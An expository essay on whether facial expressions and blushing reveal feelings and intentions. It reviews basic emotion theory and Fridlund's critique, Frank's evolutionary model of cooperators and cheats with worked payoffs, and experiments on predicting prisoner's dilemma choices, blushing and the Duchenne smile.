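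These studies show that an observer who took an unsmiling face for an unhappy one would often be wrong. They don't show that the smilers felt nothing, because a bowler could be just as happy facing the pins as facing his friends but smile only at his friends.

Fridlund also found that people's smiling varied with how social the situation was, even when they sat alone and merely believed that a friend was taking part elsewhere. In related work, people imagined happy, sad, angry or frightening situations while electrodes recorded their facial muscle activity. Their faces were more active when the imagined situation was social, even after the researchers allowed for how much emotion participants reported.

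In reply, Ekman and the psychologist Dacher Keltner, now one of the theory's main defenders, objected that the studies had not separated smiles of real enjoyment from polite ones. Fridlund answered that all the people in question had smiled while alone, when Ekman expected emotional expressions to be genuine. In 1997 Ekman also accepted that some people follow display rules when they are alone, out of habit or because they imagine how others would react.

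That concession fits the results, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because researchers can no longer assume that people who are alone aren't managing their expressions. Fridlund's view has a similar problem, because he counts a scowl at a vending machine, or at oneself, as a social act. If any solitary expression can have an imagined audience, then none can be evidence against his view unless researchers can find out separately who the person had in mind. The experiments with absent friends partly solve this, because the researcher controls what the participant believes.

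The best-known evidence for display rules is weaker than textbooks suggest. For a 1972 dissertation supervised by Ekman, Wallace Friesen filmed American and Japanese students watching stressful films. Ekman repeatedly described the results as a simple contrast in which the two groups made the same faces when alone, but the Japanese students covered their negative expressions with smiles in company.

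According to Crivelli and Fridlund, Ekman's account of the study comparing Japanese and American students left out one of its three conditions. The students watched the films alone, then with an experimenter in the room, and finally while the experimenter interviewed them. The two groups made similar faces in the first two conditions and differed only during the interview. Ekman acknowledged the missing condition in 2017 and argued that the additional similarity was further evidence that facial expressions are universal.

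The point about the similarity is fair, but display rules were supposed to produce a difference as soon as someone else was present. The interview does suggest that Japanese and American students had different habits when talking to an experimenter about something unpleasant. To show that the Japanese students were masking a negative expression, Friesen would also have had to establish that both groups felt the same and that the expression was about to appear. Crivelli and Fridlund doubt that anyone could do this.

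### How often feelings and faces go together

How well a face reveals an emotion depends on how often people make the expected expression when they feel that emotion, and how often people make it when they don't. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the main review of this question, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. They concluded that typical studies miss much of the variation in how people express and interpret emotions in real life. The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) quotes Barrett, the lead author, as saying that angry people scowl about 25% of the time and otherwise move their faces in different but meaningful ways.

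If 100 people in a group of 1,000 are angry and 25 of them scowl, while 10% of the other 900 scowl because they are puzzled or concentrating, an observer would see 25 angry scowlers and 90 who were not angry. Only about 22% of the scowls would come from angry people, and 75 angry people would go unnoticed. The 10% figure is invented, but a scowl would be strong evidence of anger only if people who were not angry almost never scowled, or if most of the group were angry to begin with.

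In a 2021 meta-analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols pooled the results of many studies that compared people's reported emotions with the faces they made. Patterson and colleagues, critics of basic emotion theory, describe the agreement between the two as modest to low.

In an experiment on surprise, Schützwohl and Reisenzein (2012) had participants enter a laboratory through a bare corridor. While they were inside, the researchers moved partitions so that the same door opened into a small bright green room with a red office chair. Almost all the participants said that they were very surprised when they left and that their faces had shown it, but only 5% had made the expression that basic emotion theory assigns to surprise. Crivelli and Fridlund report that participants who had a friend with them showed more surprise than those who were alone or with a stranger, though they didn't say they felt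 more surprised.

Other work suggests that even professional actors don't stick to the standard faces. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analyzed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, which raters sorted by 13 categories of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. Raters also judged the same face differently when they knew the scenario. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett gives the example of a close-up of Serena Williams's face, which viewers interpret differently once they learn that she has just beaten her sister at the 2008 U.S. Open.

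Defenders of basic emotion theory can question how these studies measure emotion. People may misreport what they felt, and emotions in a laboratory may be too weak to produce a full expression. Ekman has said that he won't read studies that rely on self-report. But he and Friesen had defined a genuine smile by whether the person feels a positive emotion, which is hard to check without asking. If neither self-reports nor facial expressions count as independent measures of emotion, no experiment can show whether emotions and expressions occur together.

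The strongest evidence of regularity in facial expressions comes from *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021), which used machine learning to analyze real behavior rather than posed photographs. The sample included about 6 million YouTube clips from 144 countries, according to Technology Networks' *The 16 facial expressions most commonly shared around the world*. The software identified 16 kinds of facial expression and the situations in which they appeared, such as weddings and sporting events. The links between expressions and situations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. Keltner took this as support for Darwin's view that emotional expression is universal.

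The 70% describes how similar the whole pattern of links was from region to region, not how many people at a wedding make the same face. Cowen and colleagues also linked expressions to situations, not to what anyone felt. People at weddings are usually happy, but they also want to greet and please the other guests, so the same pattern would appear if Fridlund were right. The clips all came from people with access to YouTube, many of whom have probably seen the same films and television. Still, the study counts against the idea that facial expressions are arbitrary local customs, and it makes the Trobriand result look more like an exception.

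*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) addresses the lack of data on feelings. The experiment used 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan. It found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished different emotional experiences. This is better evidence than the YouTube study that feelings affect faces, although a clear pattern across 45,000 videos may be a poor guide to what one person felt at one moment.

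### How basic emotion theory has changed

Like Darwin, Ekman originally treated expressions as leftovers from our ancestors, and he thought people had to control them to live together. After 1992 he moved toward the idea that emotions are useful, coordinated responses that evolved to deal with recurring problems. Crivelli and Fridlund argue that this later view undermines his concept of display rules, the social norms for controlling expressions, because people would have less need to suppress an expression that helps them.

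Other researchers have added to the list of emotions and now look beyond the face to posture and the voice. Some of their descriptions conflict. One group describes the expression of pride as a raised head with lowered eyes, while Tracy and a colleague describe an expanded posture with the head tilted back, hands on hips and a smile. Tracy has also found that people blind from birth, who can never have seen the pride display, can produce it effectively. This is some of the best evidence that a display can develop without imitation, though a blind child could still learn it by being told to stand tall.

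Many defenders of universal expressions also accept that these expressions have something like regional accents. Tracy cites work by Hillary Elfenbein suggesting that cultures vary them slightly, so people read members of their own group a little better. These revisions make the theory more believable but less useful for detecting lies. If every angry person scowled, a scowl would be evidence of anger, but it is much harder to draw a conclusion from one face if expressions of anger can take several forms, vary by culture and involve the voice and body as much as the face.

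### What each view implies for leakage

According to basic emotion theory, a woman who scowls briefly after losing a promotion reveals anger that she is trying to hide. Patterson and colleagues regard the idea that faces leak emotions as unverified and probably unverifiable. They think such a brief expression shows that the person has conflicting intentions. For example, parents may glare at a child for raiding the cookie jar but also smile slightly because they admire the child's cleverness.

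Their own explanation is open to a similar objection, because an intention that nobody acts on is about as hard to observe as a hidden feeling. But the explanation could be tested. If the scowl shows that the woman is inclined to fight the decision, people who scowl this way should lodge more complaints afterward than people who only smile.

The behavioral ecology view also suggests another explanation for why liars showed more negative expressions than truth-tellers at Matsumoto and Hwang's mock checkpoint. The usual interpretation is that the liars involuntarily showed guilt or fear. But Crivelli and Fridlund read a scrunched nose as a rejection of how an encounter is going, and a scowl as pressure on the other person to give way. People who want an interview to end have reason to make such faces. Liars probably want this more than most, but an innocent traveler who is about to miss a flight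 wants it too.

Fridlund gives the example of a used-car salesman who smiles warmly and cheats nearly every customer. The salesman may well enjoy his work, in which case his smile would be genuine under basic emotion theory, and his customers could read his feelings perfectly and still lose their money. Fridlund thinks they should care whether the smile predicts fair treatment. People learn this by keeping track of how someone has behaved after smiling at them before, and a first-time customer has no such record.

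## Why a signal can stay hard to fake, and whether strangers can read it

A first-time customer could rely on a salesman's warm smile if dishonest salesmen could not smile that way. The smile would then be a **hard-to-fake signal**, one that people without the underlying state cannot produce, or can produce only with great effort or sacrifice. It is not obvious why people would have such signals. Fridlund argued that evolution should eliminate displays that harm the person making them. And if an expression persuaded strangers to trust whoever wore it, cheats would have the most reason to copy it.

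### What keeps a signal honest

A signal can stay reliable if it costs fakers more than it earns them but costs honest people less. Suppose that people who seem trustworthy get business worth 5, and that the signal costs an honest person 2 and a dishonest one 8. Honest people gain 3 by sending it and dishonest people would lose 3, so receivers can believe it. If it cost everyone 2, everyone would send it and it would not help receivers tell who is honest. An oral exam in French is a reliable signal of fluency because passing it takes a fluent speaker an afternoon and most other people years of study.

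Some signals are hard to fake because of how the body is built. A big toad has a deeper croak than a small one, and a small toad can't croak that low even if doing so would scare off a rival. The croak can be reliable even if it takes little effort to produce. Darwin's idea that people cannot fully control certain muscles is a similar claim. If a muscle moved only when a person felt a particular emotion, the movement would be as reliable as the toad's croak.

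Signals that are easy to fake can also be honest when both sides want the same outcome. Two people carrying a piano downstairs have no reason to lie to each other about when to stop. But people mostly worry about lies when the other person could gain by lying. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, someone who plans to defect benefits from looking like a cooperator.

### Frank's model of cooperators and cheats

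The economist Robert Frank (1987) argues in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* that a reputation for blushing can be a great advantage when trust matters, even though a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar. For example, a shop owner who is moving abroad may need a manager she can't supervise. If she expects every applicant to steal, she will close the shop and nobody will get the job. An applicant whose conscience would stop him from stealing gives up the money he could have stolen but gets the salary, as long as the owner can tell that he has a conscience.

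Frank turned this into an evolutionary model, which *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) describes. The population contains honest people, who never cheat a partner even when nobody can punish them, and dishonest people, who always do. They play a prisoner's dilemma once with each partner. The two types differ in outward signs of emotion, such as posture, breathing, sweating and facial muscle movements.

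In a numerical example of the model, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator earns 0. A cooperator can give up 1 unit of payoff to inspect potential partners closely enough to tell the types apart and choose another cooperator.

Let h be the share of cooperators in the population. A cooperator who inspects earns 4 − 1 = 3. A cooperator who accepts anyone meets another cooperator with probability h and so earns 4h on average. Inspecting is therefore better only if 3 > 4h, or h < 0.75. If cooperators inspect, defectors can deal only with one another and earn 2. If cooperators accept anyone, defectors earn 6h + 2(1 − h) = 2 + 4h on average.

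| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who accepts anyone | Cooperator who inspects | Better choice | Defector's earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3 | Inspect | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 3 | Inspect | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 3 | Accept anyone | 5.2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3 | Accept anyone | 5.6 |

Frank assumes that the type that earns more becomes more common. When cooperators make up less than 75% of the population, they earn 3 and defectors earn 2, so the share of cooperators rises. Above 75%, cooperators stop checking for defectors, who then earn more than 5, and the share of cooperators falls. The share therefore hovers around 75%. Defectors never disappear, because cooperators stop looking for them once they are rare.

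With these payoffs and an inspection cost of c, the population settles where the share of cooperators, h, equals 1 − c/4. A cost of 0.4 gives 90% cooperators, and a cost of 2 gives 50%. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a teaching summary of Frank's argument, describes a hypothetical population in which every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Inspection would then be free, defectors could deal only with one another, and they would die out.

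The 75% figure depends on the generous assumption that one payment of 1 is enough to find a cooperative partner. If a cooperator had to pay 1 for every stranger examined, finding a partner would take 1/h inspections on average, and the expected payoff would be 4 − 1/h. This is never more than 4h, the expected payoff without inspecting. When 75% of people cooperate, the payoffs are 2.67 with inspection and 3 without, and at 50%, where inspecting does best, they are equal. Nobody would gain by inspecting, so defectors would always earn more than cooperators, and honesty would die out. If each inspection cost 0.5, inspecting would raise the expected payoff whenever between about 15% and 85% of people cooperated. So cooperation survives in the model only if strangers are readable and inspecting each one costs little.

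### How well the premises hold up

Frank assumes that people are either cooperators or defectors. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people play the game once, in one of four versions that differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose with that payoff, from 23% in one version to 60% in another. If everyone had a fixed type, the rate would have stayed the same. A defender of Frank could plausibly reply that people differ in how much temptation they can resist. But an observer would then have to judge whether a particular person will resist a particular temptation, which is harder than sorting people into two groups.

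The model also leaves out cheats who look honest. Koliofotis explains the problem with an idea from biology. In 1964 William Hamilton imagined a gene that gave its carriers a visible mark, the ability to recognize it, and a tendency to help others who had it. Richard Dawkins later called the mark a green beard. A mutation that kept the beard but removed the helpfulness, which biologists call a "falsebeard", would spread because its carriers would receive help without giving any. According to Koliofotis, Frank's model avoids this problem only by assuming that every defector looks like one. If defectors can look like cooperators, they take over and cooperation disappears.

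Koliofotis replies that an emotion such as sympathy causes both the kind behavior and the visible sign, so evolution can't remove one without changing the other. This argument works only for signs that people cannot produce without the emotion. People can smile on purpose, and some actors can cry on purpose. Someone may also feel real sympathy for a partner and take the money anyway, so the sign is genuine but misleading. Koliofotis accepts that researchers have not yet established which emotions, if any, have signs that accompany particular social behavior.

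Making the signal harder for cheats to send doesn't solve the problem permanently. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, point out that any mutation that let cheats send it as easily as cooperators do would spread. They think a continuing arms race between deceivers and skeptical observers is a more stable possibility, with frequent cooperation and occasional exploitation. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* adds that the two sides need not stay evenly matched. Frank argued that people should get better at scrutinizing others as cheats do more damage, but by the same logic they should get better at deceiving as cheating becomes more profitable.

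*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) argues that emotions can commit people to cooperate in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each player does best by cooperating if the other does too. Frank's game would become one if the reward for exploiting a cooperator fell from 6 to 3, because mutual cooperation earns each player 4. Each player would then want to show an honest intention to cooperate, and neither would gain by faking it. Guilt might make a stolen 6 dollars feel like 3, but the thief can still spend all 6, and the payoff in an evolutionary model is still 6.

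Honest people must also do at least as well as cheats. In *Altruists with Green Beards*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) agree that people can predict one another's choices better than chance, but find that selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the other player to. This is a serious problem by Frank's own standard. In a reply with the same title, Frank (2005) says that economists should add unselfish tastes to their models only if they can plausibly show that those tastes don't hamper people in competition for resources. In his theory, cooperators avoid this problem by refusing to deal with defectors. If an experimenter assigns the partners, a cooperator who recognizes a defector can avoid being exploited but can't look for a better partner, so assigned partners are a harsh test of the theory.

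### Predicting what a stranger will do

The premise that people can read strangers is the easiest to test. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had 99 strangers talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. Participants knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, and they could make non-binding promises to cooperate. Each then played against the other two and predicted their choices better than chance would.

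In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined this experiment with every replication they knew of, including three of their own. Players in all six experiments were told about the game in advance, so those who planned to defect had a reason to seem friendly. The table gives adjusted odds ratios for four experiments and the combined odds ratio for all six. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of predicting cooperation were twice as high for players who went on to cooperate as for players who defected, and 1 means the predictions were no better than chance.

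| Experiment | Players | Contact | Group size | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brosig (2002) | 143 | 10 min | 2 | 2.58 (1.67–4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 25 min | 3 or 4 | 0.90 (0.47–1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 30 min | 3 | 2.19 (1.03–4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 10–20 min | 2 or 3 | 4.00 (1.69–9.50) |
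| All six combined | 702 | 10–30 min | 2 to 4 | 2.19 (1.34–3.57) |

The experiments' results vary by more than chance would explain. Sparks and colleagues suspect that their first experiment failed because it had the largest groups, so each player learned less about each of the others. Predictions were most accurate in the third experiment, but it was also the only one in which players' decisions became known. Leaving it out lowers the combined odds ratio to 1.99. Some players had met before, but this seems to have made little difference overall.

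A combined odds ratio of 2.19 indicates modest success. A judge equally good at recognizing cooperators and defectors would be right about 60% of the time, somewhat better than the 54% typical for lies. In a group where 66% of people cooperate, this judge would be right less often than someone who predicted that everyone would cooperate. Sparks and colleagues excluded players who openly said they would defect. Those players' partners predicted correctly in every known case, so accuracy in the full groups was higher.

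Sixty percent accuracy is far from the certainty in Frank's model. If cooperators inspected their partners this accurately and dealt only with those who seemed cooperative, they would earn at most about 0.4 more per game than cooperators who accepted anyone. That would not cover an inspection cost of 1, whatever the share of cooperators. Frank could fairly answer that half an hour of talk in a laboratory reveals less than months of acquaintance or a conversation with a previous employer, but observers would then be relying on a record of behavior rather than an involuntary sign.

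### Whether the face or the words gave it away

If players know about the game before they talk, they can discuss it, and the others can evaluate a proposal to cooperate or an attempt to change the subject. Manson and colleagues argue that this turns the task into lie detection, so they designed an experiment to avoid it. They recruited 105 students for a study called "Small Talk Among Strangers", had them chat in same-sex groups of three for 10 minutes, and explained the game only afterward. For each of their two partners, students chose whether to keep $3 or transfer it to the partner, who would receive double. They then guessed what the partners had done, earning $1 for each correct guess.

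Students cooperated in 66% of the decisions. They correctly guessed their partners' decisions toward them 109 times out of 206, when chance would give 108.1, allowing for how often people cooperated and how often the guessers expected them to. Short conversations are unlikely to fully explain this near-chance accuracy, because Brosig's pairs also talked for only 10 minutes and predicted well.

The students may not have relied much on what they had seen. Their guesses matched their own choice toward the same partner 87% of the time, so a student who kept the money usually guessed that the partner had kept it too. Students may have kept the money because they expected their partner to do the same. But they chose before they guessed, and Manson and colleagues suggest that they may have been justifying their choices or assuming that others were like themselves.

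Manson and colleagues also showed videos of the conversations to people who had not taken part. Viewers who already knew about the game were right 213 times out of 411, compared with 206.6 expected by chance. Viewers who learned about it afterward were right 228 times out of 409, compared with 210.4 expected by chance, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Their advantage over chance came entirely from predictions about the opposite sex, which the researchers had not expected. Two viewers of the same conversation agreed no more often than expected by chance, which is hard to reconcile with a signal that most people can read. Viewers also did no better with the student who faced the camera than with the two in profile.

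In an earlier experiment by DeSteno and colleagues, people who crossed their arms, leaned back and touched their hands and faces more while talking to a stranger gave the stranger less in a game afterward, which suggested that these gestures were cues to how people would behave. Manson and colleagues used the same coding instructions to count the same four gestures. Students who made them more often were no more likely to defect, and the gestures didn't predict anyone's guesses about who would defect.

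However, DeSteno's group found that strangers who had talked in person predicted each other better than strangers who had only typed messages, although nobody had told them about the game. This suggests that something besides the words helped, such as the face, voice or gestures. In another experiment with an unannounced game, by Kikuchi and colleagues, only people with high general trust in others made accurate predictions. Both results conflict with Manson's, so the evidence on unannounced games is mixed.

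When a game is announced, expressions and promises may work together. Reed and colleagues, whose 2012 experiment is among the six that Sparks combined, found that people who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep the promise than people who showed contempt. This held whether or not the smile was the type that supposedly shows real enjoyment. If polite smiles also predict cooperation, the reason can't be that they are hard to fake, since almost anyone can produce one. An experiment could separate the effects of words and expressions more clearly by giving some judges only a transcript of the conversation and others only a silent video.

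Judges who see only a still photograph have no words to go on. Sparks and colleagues cite several studies, some using photographs and others video, that link people's facial features or expressions to cooperation or honesty. They note two weaknesses in much of this work: the judges never met the people they were judging, and those people often had no reason to look cooperative because they didn't know they would be playing a game. One of the photograph studies, by Little and colleagues, tested whether judges could pick out people who described themselves as cooperators, rather than people who had been observed cooperating. Sparks and colleagues think predictions are less accurate overall when judges don't meet the person.

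Even if a photograph did reveal something, it would not be the kind of signal Frank had in mind. Manson and colleagues mention evidence that men with more masculine faces cooperate less, so the shape of a man's jaw could be a weak cue to how he usually behaves, but it doesn't change when he decides to cheat. A photograph of one person also can't show whom they are dealing with, and in the small-talk experiment cooperation varied with the partner. Students were more likely to cooperate with partners whom raters found attractive, and students who scored high on a measure of callousness and manipulation were less likely to cooperate with partners who had often interrupted them.

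## Blushing and the genuine smile

A signal that changes when a person cheats, and that the person cannot control, would be more useful than the shape of a jaw. Frank's favorite example was the blush. Another candidate is the smile that reaches the eyes, which many people take as proof of real pleasure. Blushing is much harder to fake than smiling, but it is not exactly a sign of honesty.

### Why nobody can blush on purpose

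A blush is a reddening or darkening of the face, ears, neck and upper chest that occurs when small blood vessels in the skin widen and hold more blood. Leary, Britt and colleagues (1992), in the review *Social Blushing*, note that vessels in the cheeks are normally less tense than those elsewhere in the skin, so they have more room to fill. The facial vein also has receptors, unusual in veins, that make it widen. Beyond that, the physiology is poorly understood. *Seeing a Blush on the Visible and Invisible Spectrum*, a thermal imaging study, lists several possible causes and says that no single one accounts for blushing.

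People cannot widen these vessels at will, and stopping a blush is almost as hard. In one survey of chronic blushers, 62% had no strategy for coping with blushing. Biofeedback, which teaches people to control a bodily process by showing them a live measurement of it, did not help. Trying not to blush may make it worse, and some therapists have reduced patients' blushing by telling them to try to blush.

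Telling people that they are blushing can make them blush. Leary's group asked volunteers in an interview whether they were blushing. When they said no, the interviewer told them that they seemed to be starting to, and facial temperature rose immediately in well over half of them. An interrogator could do the same to an innocent suspect and then treat the blush as evidence.

Fear usually turns people pale, because adrenaline narrows the vessels in the skin. Leary and colleagues suggest that a thief caught in the act would probably not blush, even with everyone staring at him. The same question might therefore make a liar turn pale from fear of prison and an honest colleague blush from embarrassment.

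### Darwin's puzzle

Darwin called blushing "the most human of all expressions" and gave it a chapter of its own, but he thought it made the blusher suffer and the onlooker uncomfortable without helping either. He proposed that attention to any part of the body relaxes the small arteries there, and that people blush in the face because that is where they expect others to look. Leary and colleagues see little merit in this mechanism.

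Another of Darwin's observations has held up better. He wrote that people blush because they think others believe or know them to be guilty, rather than from a sense of guilt. So a shopper who is publicly accused of stealing may blush even if innocent.

The psychologists Castelfranchi and Poggi later argued that blushing works as an apology, because it shows that the blusher accepts the rule they have broken and fears the judgment of others. People can't blush at will, so a blush is more convincing than saying sorry.

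People may unknowingly rely on blushing to repair the impression they make. In an experiment that Leary and colleagues describe, researchers embarrassed volunteers by playing back recordings of them singing the song "Feelings". The experimenter told some of them that she had seen them blush. Those who thought their blush had gone unseen later described themselves more favorably on a questionnaire meant for her. The others described themselves no more favorably than people who had not been embarrassed, as if the blush had already repaired her impression of them.

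### Blushing after a betrayal

If a blush works as an apology, people should trust a blushing cheat more than one who doesn't blush. Dijk, Koenig and colleagues tested this in *Saved by the Blush* (2011) with an online prisoner's dilemma, which they described to participants as a test of moral worth. Participants imagined playing two rounds with a woman who cooperated in the first and defected in the second. They then saw a photograph of her with a neutral or embarrassed expression, and half of the photographs had a blush added with software. Finally, participants decided how much of an imaginary $10 to entrust to her.

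Participants gave more to the woman who blushed, but the effect was small. The blush explained about 2% of the variation in the amounts and only just reached statistical significance (p = .04). The blush had clearer effects on their opinions of her. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Photograph | How trustworthy | How sincerely she regretted defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
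| Neutral, no blush | 3.58 | 2.71 |
| Neutral, blush | 4.21 | 4.37 |
| Embarrassed, no blush | 3.09 | 2.25 |
| Embarrassed, blush | 3.44 | 2.35 |

The embarrassed expression, which included a lowered gaze and a slight smile, backfired because participants thought the woman was amused at having cheated them. A blush did little to persuade them that she was sorry.

The researchers analyzed 196 people and excluded another 114 who had defected before the woman did, because someone who has already cheated may not feel wronged. The blush did not make those 114 people trust her more.

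An earlier experiment with real people produced a different result. De Jong, Peters and colleagues (2002), in *Blushing after a moral transgression in a prisoner's dilemma game*, seated pairs of women about 1.8 meters apart for ten rounds of the game. All the women had scored as strongly cooperative on a questionnaire. The researchers told them that cooperating was morally superior, but secretly instructed one woman in each pair to defect in the fourth round. A sensor on her cheek measured her color, and after each round her partner rated how much she was blushing and how reliable she seemed.

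In the 25 pairs that the researchers analyzed, the defectors blushed, and their average reliability rating fell from 90 to 58 out of 100. The more a partner thought the defector was blushing, the less reliable she rated the defector (a correlation of −.45). Eighteen of the 25 partners still cooperated in the next round, and blushing made no difference to whether they did.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With 25 pairs, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between −.72 and −.07. Blushing as measured by the sensor had almost no relation to trust (.08) and little relation to the blushing that partners reported seeing (.12). De Jong and colleagues attribute the mismatch between measured and reported blushing to differences in skin and to each defector having a different observer. Partners who already felt cheated may also have been quicker to see a red face. The experiment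 therefore shows that people distrusted a partner they thought was blushing, but not that blushing caused the distrust.

### Why a blush can help or hurt

De Jong's group suspected that the partners couldn't tell whether the other woman had defected out of greed or because she was bored and playing around, and that a blush made greed seem more likely. The group tested this idea in *Blushing May Signify Guilt* (De Jong, Peters and De Cremer, 2003), two experiments in which 49 and 58 people read short stories. Blushing helped the character after an obvious accident or a deliberate offense. When it was unclear whether the character had meant to do wrong, blushing made them seem less trustworthy. *The remedial value of blushing in the context of transgressions and mishaps* (Dijk, de Jong and Peters, 2009) reported similar benefits after clear offenses when people saw photographs along with a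 story.

These results are compatible if a blush shows that people care how their behavior looks. After a clear offense, a blush makes the offender look better than someone who cheats and doesn't care. When observers don't know whether there was an offense, a blush suggests that there was something to be embarrassed about. The review *Social effects of facial blushing* (2013) likewise links the blush to a sudden awareness that one's standing with others is at risk, and concludes that its effect depends on the context.

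The 2011 experiment doesn't fully fit this account. The researchers told half the participants that the woman had been ordered to defect, which should have removed any doubt about her motive, and told the other half nothing. The blush helped her equally in both groups. The researchers suggest that the women in the 2002 experiment may have put their partners off by doing other things while blushing, such as behaving awkwardly. A photograph removes that problem, but a real blush seldom appears on a perfectly calm face.

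The 2002 experiment also provides good evidence that a blush is not a sign of dishonesty. The women who blushed were following instructions and had not chosen to cheat anyone, but they knew their partners would think they had.

This makes blushing a poor guide for an investigator. As an invented example, suppose a manager asks 100 employees about missing cash, 5 of them took some, and 60% of thieves and 40% of innocent people blush at the question. The manager will see 3 guilty blushers and 38 innocent ones, so a blush raises the chance that an employee is a thief only from 5% to about 7%. If thieves are more likely than others to turn pale with fear, a blush could even be a slight sign of innocence.

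Blushing also creates a difficulty for Frank's model, which needs a sign that identifies people who would cooperate even if nobody could find out. In one study cited by Leary and colleagues, 95% of people said they rarely or never blushed when alone, however silly or shameful their behavior. Castelfranchi and Poggi argued that people blush when they feel ashamed before others, whether or not they are privately ashamed. Someone who behaves well only when watched could therefore blush as readily as someone with a conscience. None of these experiments could show whether blushers are more cooperative, because the woman in the photographs was imaginary and the women in the pairs had been told what to choose.

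### Embarrassment and generosity

According to Live Science's *Easily Embarrassed?*, Feinberg, Willer and colleagues filmed 60 students describing embarrassing moments, such as mistaking an overweight woman for a pregnant one, and rated how embarrassed each student looked. They then gave each student 10 raffle tickets to share with a partner. The students who had looked more embarrassed gave more tickets away.

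This is closer to what Frank needed, since the partner could not punish a selfish student. But the ratings covered embarrassment in general, not blushing. The typical display was a downward glance to one side, a hand partly covering the face, and a smirk or grimace, all of which people can do on purpose.

In the group's next experiment, participants watched a man learn that he had received a perfect score on a test. The man was an actor, who reacted with embarrassment in front of some participants and with pride in front of others. Participants trusted him more when he acted embarrassed. If embarrassed people really are more generous, cheats have good reason to learn to fake embarrassment.

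A display like this can also fail in the wrong situation. Modesty about a good grade is attractive, but much the same lowered gaze and half-smile made the woman in Dijk's photographs look pleased with herself.

### What sets off a blush

People blush for many reasons unrelated to wrongdoing. Leary and colleagues list threats to a person's public image, praise, being stared at and being told one is blushing. They propose that the common cause is unwanted attention to oneself as a person. That would explain why people blush when their friends sing "Happy Birthday" to them, while actors rarely blush on stage.

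One experiment separated the effect of being watched from the effect of seeing the watchers' eyes. Volunteers sat in front of a covered two-way mirror, which the researchers then uncovered to reveal six to nine people staring at them. Some volunteers believed the audience could see them clearly, and others believed it could see only a silhouette. In half the sessions, the audience wore dark glasses. Volunteers' faces warmed more when they could see the staring eyes, but how visible they thought they were made no difference. Blushing may therefore be partly an automatic response to a stare.

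A more recent brain-scan study supports the same conclusion. In *The blushing brain*, Nikolić, di Plinio and colleagues (2024) had women aged 16 to 20 sing difficult karaoke songs, including Adele's "Hello". Later, the researchers scanned 40 of them as they watched videos of themselves, of another participant who sang about as well, and of a professional singer. To increase the women's embarrassment, the researchers told them that other participants were watching their videos at the same time.

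The women's cheeks warmed most while they watched videos of themselves. They warmed only about 0.03°C more than when the women watched the professional, and the difference from watching the other participant was not quite statistically significant. Women who blushed more had stronger activity in brain areas that the researchers associate with emotion and attention, but not in the areas people use to think about what others are thinking. Blushing was also unrelated to how embarrassed the women said they had felt.

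Nikolić and colleagues conclude that people may blush before they have reflected on how they look to others. If so, even saying that a blusher "cares how the act looks" may overstate how much thought is involved. The evidence is preliminary, since the researchers did not register their analyses in advance and had not predicted the particular brain areas they found. They also warn against inferring a mental process from the location of brain activity, because most areas have several functions.

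A blush also means different things in different people. In *Concommitants of blushing in everyday life* (2015), frequent blushers felt more shame when they blushed than infrequent blushers did, while blushing in infrequent blushers was associated with pleasant feelings. To interpret a blush, an observer would have to know how often the person blushes.

### Who can be seen to blush

Blushing can be hard to see on dark skin. Blood fills the vessels of the face in the same situations, but onlookers may see only a slight darkening or nothing at all. Leary and colleagues point out that this is a problem for any theory in which blushing evolved to influence others, especially if early humans had dark skin. They offer three speculative answers. Early human skin may have been light enough to show a blush, blushing may have begun for some other reason and gained a social use later, or it may have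 evolved together with lowered eyes and nervous smiling, which are visible on anyone.

In the early nineteenth century, some Europeans claimed that other races did not blush and therefore lacked moral feeling, and used this to justify slavery and colonization. A juror or employer who expects remorse to show as redness could unintentionally repeat part of that mistake.

How visible a blush is also depends on the experimental conditions. In *Facial blushing influences perceived embarrassment and related social functional evaluations*, Thorstenson, Pazda and Lichtenfeld showed 97 students pairs of photographs of the same face, one slightly redder than the other. The students judged the redder face more embarrassed 81% of the time, more sincere in its apology 63% of the time, and easier to forgive 61% of the time. When 79 people did the task online, on screens the researchers could not calibrate,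 the figures fell to 66%, 51% (no better than chance) and 58%.

Seeing the two faces side by side probably made the difference easier to notice than it would be in conversation. On an angry face, the redness made the person look angrier as well as more embarrassed.

### The smile that reaches the eyes

A person can smile with one pair of muscles, the zygomatic majors, which pull up the corners of the mouth. In the nineteenth century, the French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne noticed that smiles of real pleasure also involve the orbicularis oculi, the ring of muscle around each eye, which lifts the cheeks and wrinkles the skin at the outer corners. He believed that people could not move this muscle at will. Ekman later named this combination the **Duchenne smile**.

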